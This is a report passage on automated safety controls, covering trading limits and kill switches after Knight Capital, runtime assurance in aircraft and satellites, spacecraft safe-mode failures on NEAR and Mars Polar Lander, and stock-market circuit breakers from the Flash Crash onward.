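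The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, makes the same point in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It says that checking individual child orders isn't enough, and that firms should also apply limits to the parent order and to the running total of its child orders, so that a program stuck in a loop can't exceed the amount the customer asked for. This check would have caught Power Peg very early, because it compares what the program has done with what it was supposed to do, whereas a cap on the firm's money would have taken effect only once the positions were large.

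The cap is still necessary because a fault may involve many parent orders or none. The cap has to cover the whole firm, because 20 trading desks with limits of $50 million each can together build up $1 billion without any desk breaking a rule. A shared component such as SMARS can also create positions that no desk is monitoring. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, and one group had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit their profit-and-loss limits. Knight had no equivalent for the firm as a whole, and its position limits ignored outstanding orders.

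It also matters where the checks are. Knight had several controls that examined orders before they reached SMARS, but the 212 customer orders contained no errors. The error arose afterwards, inside SMARS, the last program to handle orders before they went to the market. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control at that point, such as one comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

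Such a control has to be separate from the program it checks. Power Peg once limited itself by counting shares, but a software change removed that limit without anyone realising. A separate checker with its own count would have survived the change, much as Earth Observing-1's flight software could reject a bad command whatever had gone wrong in the planner. ESMA recommends coding firm limits into the trading algorithm itself where possible, which makes them harder to evade, but Knight's experience is a strong reason to keep limits outside the algorithm as well.

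Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed ten trading firms and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls (*Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). Many ran these checks on an internal server, so that an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Some firms, though, had not clearly decided or written down who was responsible for the controls.

### Testing, monitoring and kill switches in Europe

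The American rule focuses on the moment before an order enters the market. Its text doesn't mention software testing or a kill switch, although the SEC treated Knight's careless installation and its lack of an emergency procedure as breaches of the general duty to manage risk. The European rules, which come under a law called MiFID II, explicitly cover testing and kill switches. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6. Britain has kept its own version.

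Under RTS 6, a firm must test a trading algorithm away from its live systems, and a designated person must authorise its use. Before deployment, the firm sets limits on the number of securities the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it may use. The FCA found that some firms start with small pilot trades and examine them closely. Each year, a firm must also check that its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed the delays in Knight's monitoring tool.

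Every important change to the live system needs a review beforehand, and the firm must record who made the change and who approved it. These rules would not necessarily have saved Knight, because its new code worked on the servers that had it. Someone also had to check that every server had the new code. ESMA raises the newer concern that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component.

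RTS 6 requires price collars and limits on order value, order size and messages. It also requires a throttle that switches the trading system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The throttle addresses a runaway like Knight's most directly, because the program can't resume on its own.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team that doesn't report to that trader must both watch the trading as it happens. According to ESMA, the head of a trading desk doesn't count as independent of the desk's traders. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event. At Knight's average rate, five seconds was enough to make about 7,400 trades and build up $12 million of unwanted positions before anyone had read the alert.

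The kill switch, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality", must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. To cancel selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or customer sent each order. ESMA advises that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them. According to the exchange rules, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, a firm that can't cancel its orders itself can ask the exchange to do it.

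A kill switch cancels only orders that haven't traded. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have held roughly $1.5 billion of positions, assuming it had built them up at the average rate. A firm also has to shut down the trading program, which will otherwise keep sending orders. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for that shutdown and for managing the remaining positions without disrupting the market.

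### Tight limits in volatile markets

The main objection to hard limits is that they can block good orders just when traders most need to act. In the 2010 Flash Crash, American prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes. A 5 per cent collar based on the price just before the fall would have rejected orders at the market price, including orders from firms trying to reduce their risk. The FCA describes algorithmic traders as a major source of liquidity. If many of them hit their limits at once, it becomes harder for everyone to find someone to buy from or sell to.

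One response is to fit the limits to the circumstances. Most firms in the FCA's review adjusted their checks to the type of algorithm and asset. ESMA expects firms to take account of volatility, and considers it good practice to update limits during the day as conditions change, when feasible.

Limits can also have two levels. A "soft block" warns the trader as an order approaches a limit, and the trader can override it, preferably by doing something deliberate such as entering the order again. A "hard block" is a limit that the trader can't override or avoid by splitting the order. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade, after the risk team has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. This may take too long to save the trade, but it stops the person under the most pressure to trade from lifting the limit alone.

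The objection is much stronger for price collars than for caps on total positions. When prices swing widely, an unusual price is weaker evidence of a mistake, so a wider collar makes sense. But the firm has no more money to lose than before, and each dollar of stock it holds is riskier. RTS 6 ties risk limits to the firm's capital and requires firms to adjust them as prices and liquidity change. In a turbulent market, a firm might reasonably widen its collars while lowering its position cap.

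It is harder to establish how much good trading the limits prevent. ESMA expects firms to record how often each control is triggered and to use the results when they revise the settings. But the count doesn't show whether the blocked orders were errors or sound trades, so someone has to review them to find out.

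## Automatic takeover, safe states and the danger of stopping

A trading limit can just block an order, because the firm then keeps the positions it already had. Blocking a command doesn't make a moving vehicle safe, because a car that doesn't accelerate may still be heading for a wall, and something else has to brake or steer. The standard engineering solution is runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-tested checker monitors a complex controller and switches to a backup before recovery becomes impossible.

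*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the four parts of the best-known version, the Simplex architecture. The complex controller does the normal work. It may be a neural network, a large program or a human pilot, and nobody has proved that it always acts safely. The monitor checks for an approaching safety violation, such as a flight path that runs into a hillside. The safety controller does one limited thing, such as braking, and the decision logic chooses which controller's command reaches the vehicle. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs on the small parts and leave the complex controller unverified.

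### When the backup must take over

Suppose a driverless vehicle is moving at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*, and its brakes can slow it at a constant rate *a*. The brakes don't bite at once. The monitor checks only at intervals, the computer needs time to switch controllers, and the brakes need time to build up pressure. If these delays add up to *t*, the vehicle covers a distance of *v* × *t* before it starts to slow. Braking then takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/2*a*. The complex controller can therefore keep control only while

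d > vt + v²/2a

and the backup must take over before the two sides become equal. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 10 metres for the delay and 40 for the braking.

| Speed (m/s) | Delay (s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Takeover distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
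| 20 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 90 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 5 | 180 |

Doubling the speed more than triples the distance, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed. The third row could represent a wet road. On that road, a monitor set for dry conditions would not take over until the obstacle was 50 metres away, and the vehicle would hit it at about 14 metres per second. A monitor always set for wet conditions would intervene 40 metres too early on a dry road. The backup's guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the monitor's figures for the delay and the brakes.

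Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, give the general form of the rule. They describe safety as a list of conditions, each written as a quantity *h* that must not fall below zero. In the braking example, *h* is *d* − *vt* − *v*²/2*a*. The switch then works as follows:

command sent = the complex controller's command, if the predicted path keeps every h ≥ 0; otherwise the backup's command

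The conditions have to describe the situations from which the backup can still succeed. If *h* is just the distance *d*, they require only that the vehicle has not hit anything. A vehicle one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second meets that requirement but is certain to crash.

A switch is also abrupt. The alternative is a filter that changes the complex controller's command only as much as needed to keep every condition satisfied. The filter might brake gently at 70 metres, whereas a switch would do nothing until 50 metres and then brake hard.

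### Fighter aircraft and satellites

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used an automatic takeover system in F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The complex controller in this case is the pilot, who may have blacked out in a tight turn or be concentrating on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

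One of the pilots it saved was a foreign trainee with the Arizona Air National Guard who had lost consciousness, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. Fighter Sweep, a website about military flying, describes the save of a student pilot whose dive from 17,000 feet would have reached the ground in about 15 seconds. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet (about 2,670 metres) and 652 knots, when the aircraft had less than eight seconds left at that rate. Most blackouts of this kind can last far longer than the dive, according to the site.

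Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The saves show that the takeover works in service, but confirming the 98 per cent would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

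One design requirement listed by Air Combat Command is that the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. Fighter pilots sometimes fly low on purpose, and an early pull-up could ruin a sound manoeuvre. The designers therefore want the system to take over as late as the aircraft's performance allows, which leaves little room for error in its prediction.

Hobbs and colleagues applied runtime assurance to satellites in the STARS research programme. They trained neural networks by trial and error in simulation to fly around another satellite and inspect it. For a simplified two-dimensional docking task, researchers proved that a network would always dock and never hit the other satellite too fast. Such proofs still work only for small systems with simple motion, so the team put a filter between the network and the thrusters.

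The filter enforced limits on separation, speed, temperature, battery charge and fuel, among others, and kept cameras from pointing at the Sun. It also kept the satellite on a path that would not lead to a collision even if the thrusters failed and it drifted without power for an extended period. The team also developed a backup that steers the satellite into an elliptical path around the other satellite, where it can remain without using fuel. On processors suitable for spacecraft, most versions of the filter took less than two milliseconds to run.

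In the experiments, a network that was trained with the filter but not penalised for triggering it came to depend on the filter in risky situations instead of learning to avoid them. Engineers who train a controller with such a filter therefore have to penalise each takeover. STARS has tested all this only in simulation and in laboratories, partly with drones that imitate the motion of satellites.

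### A safe state that lasts two weeks

Spacecraft have used safe mode, a simpler form of runtime assurance, for decades. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes the practice behind it, which the laboratory used on the Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini missions. It covers faults in the spacecraft and does not require protection against sabotage.

Its first rule is that engineers put an automatic response on board only if it's impractical for controllers on Earth to respond, or if the fault needs action within two weeks of its detection. Controllers handle everything else. Even when the spacecraft responds automatically, they diagnose the fault and return the craft to normal operation. This keeps the onboard software small and leaves the hard judgements to people who have time to make them.

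The onboard response usually has to give engineers time to find the cause of the fault and test a remedy. It cancels the stored sequence of commands, turns off equipment the spacecraft doesn't need and points the spacecraft so that it can communicate. The spacecraft must then be able to stay in this safe state without help for about two weeks. The break in contact with Mars that began in December 2025 lasted 18 days, so a fault at the start of it would have required a longer stay in the safe state.

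If the craft can't meet all its needs at once, it must protect its hardware first, then its ability to receive commands, and then its ability to send reports. Receiving comes before sending because controllers can still try commands on a craft they can't hear, but they can't act on reports from a craft that can't receive commands.

Another rule forbids the craft from automatically resuming an ordinary sequence that a protective response has cancelled, because the conditions that caused the fault may still exist and the later commands may depend on steps that never took place. A further rule requires that if the software enters a protective response when nothing is wrong, this must not endanger the craft or the mission. JPL requires two independent detections at the same time where one bad sensor could otherwise falsely trigger a drastic response, such as an irreversible switch to spare hardware.

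A system may have to keep working to stay in a safe state. The Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere, is often out of contact when it is closest to the Sun. Jones, Fretz and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems*, explain that it must keep its heat shield towards the Sun, control the angle of its solar panels and run their cooling system without interruption. Turning everything off would therefore be among the most dangerous things it could do. The probe instead has three safe modes, one for problems with power or heat, one for computer problems and one for communication problems.

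### When finishing comes first

An automatic takeover that prevents a collision could still leave a vehicle unable to complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work on runtime assurance for vehicles focuses on immediate dangers such as collisions. The paper instead tests whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget.

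In spaceflight the conflict is sharpest during a critical event, a step that must succeed when it is due. For example, a spacecraft approaching a planet has to fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit. If protective software stops the burn, the craft flies past the planet, perhaps undamaged but unable to carry out its main purpose. JPL therefore reverses its usual priorities and puts completing the event ahead of protecting the craft until the event is over. Engineers may disable some alarms for the event, and the rule that a false alarm must be harmless becomes only a goal.

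Hayden and Tumer separate "hard" critical events, whose failure is irreversible, from "soft" ones, from which the mission may recover. A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, and assume that a real fault would destroy the craft if it carried on. Let *s* be the probability that the mission survives if the craft stops. Carrying on is then the better choice if

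1 − p > s

With no second chance to enter orbit, *s* is zero, so the craft should carry on even if the alarm is 90 per cent likely to be real. If a later attempt would have a 95 per cent chance of success, the craft should stop once *p* exceeds 5 per cent. But *s* also has to include the risk that the stop itself goes wrong, which designers can easily overlook.

### NEAR: a false alarm and a faulty abort

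On 20 December 1998, NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft (NEAR) was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to catch up with the asteroid Eros. This was close to a soft critical event, because the team had loaded commands for a second attempt the next day and planned others in case that failed. It therefore made sense to let the software abort a bad burn. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board's *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999) describes what happened.

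The software was supposed to stop the engine if the craft accelerated sideways at more than 0.10 metres per second squared, which could mean that the thrust was out of control. When the engine started, it gave the craft a normal jolt that probably exceeded 0.15, and the software shut the engine down within a fraction of a second. The engine had fired in flight only once before, in July 1997. The data from that burn showed a similar jolt, but nobody had appreciated its significance. The board concluded that the software should have ignored the sensors during start-up, or at least used a higher threshold.

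A false alarm should have cost the mission a day. However, the list of commands for an abort left out the step that returned control of the craft's orientation from its thrusters to its reaction wheels, which are spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft without using fuel. The trouble developed in stages:

1. The craft began a 19-degree turn to point its solar panels at the Sun. It used its large thrusters, which set it turning too fast.
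2. After 24 seconds, the abort commands cut the power to the thrusters. The wheels took over, but couldn't stop the turn in time, and the craft swung past the Sun.
3. The software prepared to remove the excess spin with the thrusters, which first needed a 30-minute warm-up. A separate error restarted the timer, so the wait lasted 37 minutes.
4. When that firing ended, another error left the thrusters powered for several seconds too long. Because the craft still had orders to steer with them, it fired them to turn back to the Sun and gained more spin.
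5. A second firing ran past its limit of 300 seconds. A protective rule switched to a backup computer, which restored control by the wheels.

The missing step was corrected about 47 minutes after the abort. In the board's simulations the craft soon recovered from this point, but the real craft did not. Its protective rules switched computers five times, reached their limit on switching, and then stopped restricting how long the thrusters could fire. One later firing lasted more than 1,000 seconds. The craft lost 29 kilograms of fuel, and its voltage fell so low that it turned off its data recorder and erased the evidence.

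Nobody on Earth could have helped in the first stages. A signal took almost 21 minutes each way, and contact broke off 37 seconds after the abort. Contact resumed 27 hours later, too late for the second attempt the team had prepared for the next day. By then, the craft had stabilised itself in its most basic safe mode, turning slowly with its solar panels towards the Sun.

A successful burn on 3 January 1999 put NEAR on course to reach Eros in February 2000, 13 months late. The spacecraft had enough fuel for its original mission but almost none to spare. The board ran more than 128 simulations but never fully explained the later hours. It found that the protective software had kept the battery from draining completely but may also have prolonged the trouble.

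The protection failed partly because several errors combined. JPL's practice requires engineers to design for only one fault at a time, with recovery from several as a goal. That is reasonable for independent hardware failures but less so for software errors, because an abort may be the first time several rarely used pieces of code run together. A cap on total thruster time would have saved fuel on NEAR, but it might have left the craft tumbling with a flat battery.

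The abort commands had received too little review and testing. A single round of testing isn't enough either, as a later mission showed. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Cancro and Trela, 2009) describes how a simulated clock failure left one of NASA's twin STEREO spacecraft unresponsive during ground tests. The team fixed the software, and the craft passed a repeat of the test, but later versions of the software exposed the same flaw again. The clock test was not among the ten that the team repeated after each change, so nobody noticed until another group used the old tests to check a simulator.

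### Mars Polar Lander: a signal kept in memory

NEAR's engine could fire again later after the software stopped it, but Mars Polar Lander's engines had to keep running until the lander reached the ground. They then had to stop within 50 milliseconds so that the lander didn't tip over. To ensure this, the designers let a signal from any one of the lander's three legs shut the engines off.

Each leg had a magnetic sensor, which the software read 100 times a second. Two positive readings in a row counted as a touchdown. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, which could cause a false signal. In ground tests, this signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always gave two positive readings, and one of between 10 and 20 milliseconds sometimes did, depending on when the readings fell.

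The JPL Special Review Board's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* reports that the software then stored the result as "true", although it could not yet act on it. At 40 metres, when the radar reading enabled the software to respond to a touchdown, it first checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensors passed. But the software had never cleared the stored result, so it shut off the engines. Engineers on the next lander project corrected this with one extra line of code that reset the stored value before each new check.

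The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second. Mars's gravity, at about 3.7 metres per second squared, would have accelerated it over the last 40 metres to

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

against a planned landing speed of 2.4. There was no way to take the stop back, because the fall lasted little more than two seconds.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so the evidence is indirect. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the JPL Special Review Board had little doubt that an early engine shutdown was the cause, though it could not exclude others. Engineers had left the requirement to ignore the sensors at higher altitudes out of the software specification, so nobody tested for it. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists listed an early shutdown as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the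 software convinced them that it could not happen.

The board's evidence suggests that requiring signals from two legs instead of one would not have been enough. In two later tests with a similar lander, the first produced a false touchdown signal on one leg and the second on two. The sensors were separate, but the same event disturbed all of them. JPL's demand for independent detections is more useful if it means different kinds of evidence, which the missing altitude check would have supplied. The radar worked only down to about 40 metres, so it could not have confirmed a real touchdown, but it could have shown that any touchdown signal above that height was false.

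The STEREO team later used evidence of this kind when a switch on one of the spacecraft indicated that its main antenna had not fully unfolded. According to Cancro and Trela, engineers compared the craft's slight rotation during the unfolding with that of its twin, whose antenna had worked. The rotations matched, so the engineers concluded that the switch was faulty and the antenna was fine.

### No surface to return to

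An underwater vehicle in open water has a fairly good safe state. If something goes wrong, it can drop a weight, float to the surface and send its position by satellite, and a ship can collect it. Under an ice shelf, dropping the weight would press the vehicle against the underside of the ice, where it has no satellite link and no ship can reach it. Even a false alarm would be dangerous, because the vehicle may then be too buoyant to dive again.

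The other ways to wait are no better. A vehicle that settles on the seabed saves power, but its battery still runs down, and people may be unable to retrieve it. Hovering uses power faster. People can help the vehicle only once it is outside the ice, so it has to complete a journey to stop safely, and the whole trip back is in effect a critical event.

The vehicle therefore needs a rule for turning round that resembles the braking rule:

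remaining battery time > distance to open water ÷ speed on the way back + reserve

A hypothetical vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second and has 24 hours of battery time. In still water and with no reserve, it could travel in for 12 hours and return. If a current of 0.2 metres per second helped it on the way in and opposed it on the way out, it would have to turn back after about 10 hours and 24 minutes. If it turned back after 12 hours instead, its battery would run out 17 kilometres short of open water.

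Planning for limited battery time is easier than planning for faults. A vehicle that has lost track of its position, damaged its propeller or become trapped can't carry out the plan, however much power it has left. Its designers can program different responses to different faults, such as retracing its route when it meets an obstacle ahead. But some faults have no good response, and there is no record of which kind the vehicle Ran met before it was lost.

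### Three questions for a stop mechanism

These cases suggest three questions to ask about anything meant to make a machine safe by stopping it: what state does it leave the machine in, how long can that state last, and who can restart the machine?

| Stop mechanism | State it leaves | How long the state lasts | Who can restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe mode under JPL's practice | Protected and able to receive commands | About two weeks | Controllers on Earth |
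| Auto GCAS | Flying away from the ground | Seconds or minutes, until the aircraft needs a pilot again | The pilot, once conscious |
| NEAR's faulty abort | Turning too fast, still set to steer with thrusters | Low voltage within an hour | Nobody on Earth for 27 hours |
| Mars Polar Lander's early engine cut-off | Falling from 40 metres | About two seconds | Nobody |
| Dropping a weight under ice | Pressed against the ice | Until the battery runs out | Nobody, unless someone can reach it |
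| A trading firm's kill switch | Orders cancelled, positions still open | Depends on how fast prices move | Authorised staff |

The second answer must be longer than the response lag. Auto GCAS barely meets this condition if the pilot stays unconscious. A trading firm may meet it on a quiet day but fail it in a crash, when its open positions lose money by the minute.

JPL's rule that people should restart a cancelled sequence works only if the craft can still receive their commands. Spacecraft therefore often carry a timer that signals a possible problem with the link if no command arrives for a set period. On the Parker Solar Probe, this timer running out triggers the safe mode meant for re-establishing contact with Earth.

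Mars Polar Lander had such a timer, and the review board found two errors in it after the loss. It was supposed to switch to a spare receiver after 24 hours without a command. But if the main receiver had failed during the descent, the software would have waited for a command through that same receiver before starting the countdown. The timer also reset to 24 hours whenever the lander woke from sleep, and the lander was never awake that long. A separate sequence would have switched receivers a few days after landing. If the lander had entered safe mode after that sequence started but before the switch, it would have cancelled the sequence and stayed on the broken receiver.

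## Pausing many fast systems at once

A firm's position cap or kill switch protects that firm, but if dozens of firms stop buying at once, sellers have nobody to sell to. Exchanges therefore also use circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading in one stock or a whole market when a measure, usually price, crosses a threshold.

### How harmless rules add up

Suppose each of 100 firms limits its risk by selling $5 million of shares for every 1 per cent fall in the market, and every $1 billion of sales pushes prices down by another 1 per cent. One firm's response to a 1 per cent fall lowers prices by 0.005 per cent, which nobody would notice. The 100 firms together lower them by half a per cent. They then respond to that fall as well, and to the next. If *k* is the further fall that each 1 per cent fall causes, and *k* is below 1, the falls add up to

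total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − k)

Here *k* is 0.5, so an initial fall of 2 per cent grows to 4 per cent. If half the buyers withdraw, the same sales might move prices twice as far. *k* would then reach 1, and prices would keep falling until something outside the loop changed. Real markets are less regular, because low prices usually attract new buyers. No firm in the example has broken its own limits, and none could work out *k* from its own records.

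### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, reconstructed such a case in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timeline and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

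Limiting the program to a small share of trading volume keeps it from overwhelming the market only if high volume means there are many willing buyers. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, but about ten minutes later they began selling forcefully to reduce their holdings. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010).

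The fast traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which the joint report calls a "hot potato" effect. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, about 49 per cent of the total, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Under the 9 per cent rule, that volume required the sale of about 2,400 more contracts in the following minute.

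By 2:45:28, buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, so at its average pace it could have used up the remaining orders in about 23 seconds. The price had fallen by 5.1 per cent.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match them (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by 6.4 per cent in 23 minutes.

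Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate, so the pause could help only by breaking the loop between programs, giving buy orders time to collect before anyone could sell into them. This is a single case, and nobody can know whether buyers would have returned without the pause.

The pause did not cover individual stocks, many of which kept falling. The joint report found that many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically because prices were moving so sharply. Each stop protected a firm from trading on bad data, but together they removed much of the demand for shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

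The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism for slowing trading in a stock, but other exchanges did not slow down with it. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, regulators' early hypothesis was that this mismatch made the fall worse. Orders could move to exchanges with fewer buyers. The market-wide circuit breaker of the time did not trigger because it required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the index fell by a little over 9 per cent.

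### The dispute over causes

The joint report gave the large sale a central role. The Chicago exchange objected that the sale was a small share of the day's volume, and that the program completed more than half of it while prices were recovering. This is a good argument that the sale wasn't enough on its own to cause the fall in prices, but it could still have been the trigger, because the same order can do far more damage when there are few buyers.

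Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Just before a price moved, they were much more likely than traditional market makers (traders who stand ready to buy and sell) to take the last 100 contracts available at that price. On an ordinary day this speeds up a price change by milliseconds, but during a fall it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner.

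In April 2015, American prosecutors brought 22 criminal charges against the trader Navinder Sarao. They accused him of "spoofing", or placing orders he planned to cancel to mislead others about supply and demand. According to Encyclopedia.pub, these included thousands of E-mini orders just before the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His orders may have added to the pressure on prices, but the CFTC said he had switched off his main program about five minutes before the low, so those orders alone can't explain the final plunge.

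The disagreement matters less for a circuit breaker than for a rule against one kind of trader, because a pause triggered by price can interrupt a fall whether it began with a clumsy sale, a fraud or a rumour.

### From reference price to pause

Within weeks of the crash, American exchanges introduced temporary five-minute pauses for stocks whose price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators later made 14 recommendations, including extending the temporary measures. The pauses were flawed because a trade at a bad price had to happen before it could trigger one, so a single mistyped order could halt a sound stock.

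The replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, came into use from April 2013. It forbids trades in each stock outside a price band around a reference price, normally the average trade price over the previous five minutes. The reference changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 per cent. For large companies' shares above $3, the band is 5 per cent either way for most of the day and 10 per cent in the last 25 minutes. Smaller companies' shares above $3 have a 10 per cent band, and cheaper shares have wider ones.

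Take a large company's stock with a reference price of $50 at 11 a.m.:

1. The band runs from $47.50 to $52.50, and no exchange may carry out a trade outside it.
2. A wave of selling uses up the buy orders until the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell is $47.50. The stock enters a "limit state", in which trades at $47.50 are still possible but lower ones are not.
3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $47.50 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, ordinary trading continues.
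4. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange.
5. The listing exchange collects orders and reopens the stock with an auction at a single price. If that price is $46, the new band runs from $43.70 to $48.30.

The 15 seconds are meant to distinguish a momentary gap in orders from a real shortage of buyers. Pausing all exchanges at once addresses the mismatch between them in 2010.

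Because the reference price moves, the bands limit how fast a stock can fall but not how far. A stock that loses 0.5 per cent a minute stays only 1 or 2 per cent below its five-minute average, so it never reaches a 5 per cent band and loses 26 per cent in an hour without a pause. Regulators accept this because a steady decline gives people time to judge whether the price is right.

The market-wide circuit breaker does measure the size of a fall. Since 2013 it has compared the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day. The middle column assumes a close of 6,000:

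| Fall from previous close | Index level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 5,580 | 15-minute pause, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13 per cent | 5,220 | Another 15-minute pause, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20 per cent | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

The first two levels can each stop trading only once a day. Neither applies in the last 35 minutes, when a pause could prevent investors from completing trades before the close.

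### More than a thousand pauses on 24 August 2015

The new bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy caused heavy selling at the opening in New York. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. The market-wide breaker did not halt trading because the S&P 500 fell by less than the 7 per cent needed to trigger it.

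An exchange-traded fund is a basket of investments that trades like a single share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because professional traders buy the fund when it costs less than the basket and sell the shares inside it, or do the reverse. To do this, they need current prices for those shares and must be able to trade them. That morning many stocks opened late or were paused, so the traders couldn't value the baskets or protect themselves against losses, and many withdrew. Some funds fell by 30 per cent or more while the shares they held had fallen by less than 10 per cent.

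The pauses then led to more pauses. When a fund was paused, traders could no longer use it to offset the risk of holding another. A fund that reopened at far too low a price also received a new band around that price. As it rose back toward a sensible value, it hit the upper limit and paused again, so a rule meant to stop prices from running away slowed their correction.

The exchanges and the SEC changed three things over the next two years. First, when a stock opened without a trade, they used the previous day's close as its first reference price instead of the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which could be absurd when few people were quoting. Second, they barred other exchanges from resuming trade in a stock until its listing exchange had reopened it. Third, they let the listing exchange extend a pause in steps of five minutes, widening the range of acceptable auction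 prices each time, so that a stock would not reopen while buy and sell orders were still badly out of balance.

These changes improved how trading resumes after a pause more than how it stops. The underlying problem remains, because pausing one stock can still deprive traders of information they need to price other assets.

### Do thresholds attract the falls they are meant to stop?

A trader who expects a pause may sell early to avoid being trapped in it. If enough traders do this, the market reaches the threshold for a pause sooner, or reaches it when it otherwise would not have. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that a circuit breaker could increase price swings in this way.

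On 4 January 2016, China began pausing stock trading for 15 minutes when its main index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and halting it for the rest of the day when the fall reached 7 per cent. The market hit both thresholds that day. On 7 January, it hit the first within 15 minutes of opening and the second about two minutes after the pause ended. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry when trading resumed. Regulators suspended the scheme after four trading days.

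The American thresholds are six points apart, and the experience there was calmer. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent and triggered a pause on four days. It never reached the second threshold of 13 per cent, though it closed 12 per cent down on 16 March. An industry working group that studied those days found no significant magnet effect. But on three of them the index crossed the first threshold within about six minutes of the opening, so the group had little trading before the pause to study.

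In a 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which capped each stock's daily price movement, Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of the same effect towards the lower limit. Daily limits can lock a trader out for much longer than a five-minute pause, so the result may not apply to shorter pauses.

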